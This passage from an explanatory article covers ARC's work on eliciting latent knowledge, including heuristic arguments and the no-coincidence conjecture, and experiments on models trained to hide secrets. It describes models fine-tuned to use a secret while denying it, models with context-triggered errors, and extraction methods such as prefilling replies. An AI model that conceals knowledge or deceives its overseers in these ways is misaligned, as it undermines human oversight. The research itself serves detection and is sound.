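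If there were no efficient way to distinguish tampering from safety, rewarding honest answers would be useless, because no reporter could compute them, and studying the predictor's internals would not help either. People would have to rely on other measures, such as making it harder to tamper with the sensors than to protect the diamond. The researcher who wrote the post knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient test. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. He also conceded that such a case might not count as a failure of ELK, since a predictor that can't distinguish tampering from safety arguably doesn't know which is happening.

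### Heuristic arguments and the no-coincidence principle

ARC hopes to explain why a network behaves as it does without a full proof. It uses heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating things as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related. One example is estimating the average of λ(n) over the numbers up to 2^30. This is the function from the parity problem that is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

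Suppose we compute λ for 1,000 random numbers and the values add up to 40. Ordinary sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04, because it assumes that the other values resemble these. A heuristic estimate starts at 0 and adds only what we have learned, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. Sampling relies on unseen cases resembling seen ones, and this is the assumption that fails for the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* roughly defines a "mechanistic" analysis of a model as one that doesn't make this assumption.

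This approach depends on surprising behaviour having an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, we would expect somebody to explain why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never give the same output for two different inputs.

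Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Say that C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice, such that:

- for every C with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

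If n = 10, then 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Under a random permutation, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly e^(−1,024). Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones, and this fact could serve as the advice. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has short advice of some kind.

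The conjecture is closely related to P versus NP. Given any ordinary circuit D with n inputs, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. It leaves them unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. This reversible circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would give short certificates for unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP. ARC's version is much weaker, because V may wrongly accept some circuits as long as it rejects 99% of random ones.

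This relation also shows how hard the conjecture would be to refute. If P = NP, a verifier could decide property P exactly, without any advice. It would reject 99% of random circuits, provided they behave even roughly like random permutations. Under that assumption, refuting the conjecture would prove P ≠ NP, so a refutation would have to get past every barrier to proving P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it is independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance.

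The conjecture, which ARC formulated in 2023, still appears to be open. The version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* posted on a discussion forum says that ARC's belief in its research programme partly depends on the conjecture, but that nobody at ARC had worked on it directly for a while. In March 2025, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argued that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

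Even a proof would not solve ELK. It would show that short advice exists for one unusual property of circuits, but not how to find that advice, which might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way. To apply the idea to the diamond, ARC would need mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to recognise when a prediction looks good for a different reason than it did in training. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to state the hope for such a method as a precise conjecture.

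The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC turned in 2025 to a more concrete goal, estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC has since done this for simple networks, on average over random weights. Trained weights are not random, and most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC therefore plans to track structure as it forms during training instead of looking for it in the finished network.

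### Experiments on hidden knowledge

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden knowledge they already know, so they usually put it there themselves. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could often recover the right answer regardless of the models' output.

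Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025).

| Secret | Training examples that use the secret | What an auditor had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about | 300 conversations | The word, in one guess |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | 43,000 | The instruction, in five guesses |
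| The user's gender | 500 | Male or female, in one guess |

They also trained the models on questions designed to extract the secret, so that asking for it directly would not work. The auditor was a smaller language model that received the output of one elicitation method at a time.

The most effective methods needed no access to the models' internals. In one, the researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue. In another, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret seemed to have less effect. Two methods that read the internals also consistently improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. One finds the words that a middle layer's activity makes most likely, and the other breaks that activity into features that people can interpret.

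This ranking is compatible with the argument from equal answers, which leaves the internals as one of the few places to look, because that argument concerns only the cases that people label in training. A reply that somebody else has begun falls outside those cases, and these models behaved differently when given one. A human simulator of the kind Christiano and colleagues imagine would not have this weakness, because it would report what a person would believe however anyone phrased the question.

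The secrets were also a word, an instruction and a gender, all of which people have concepts for. The experiments therefore don't test ontology identification, which Christiano and colleagues consider a crucial part of the problem. In their game, one plausible failure is enough to defeat a method, even if it has worked on three kinds of model. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, add that success on test models whose secrets are easy to elicit is little evidence that a method would work on more capable models.
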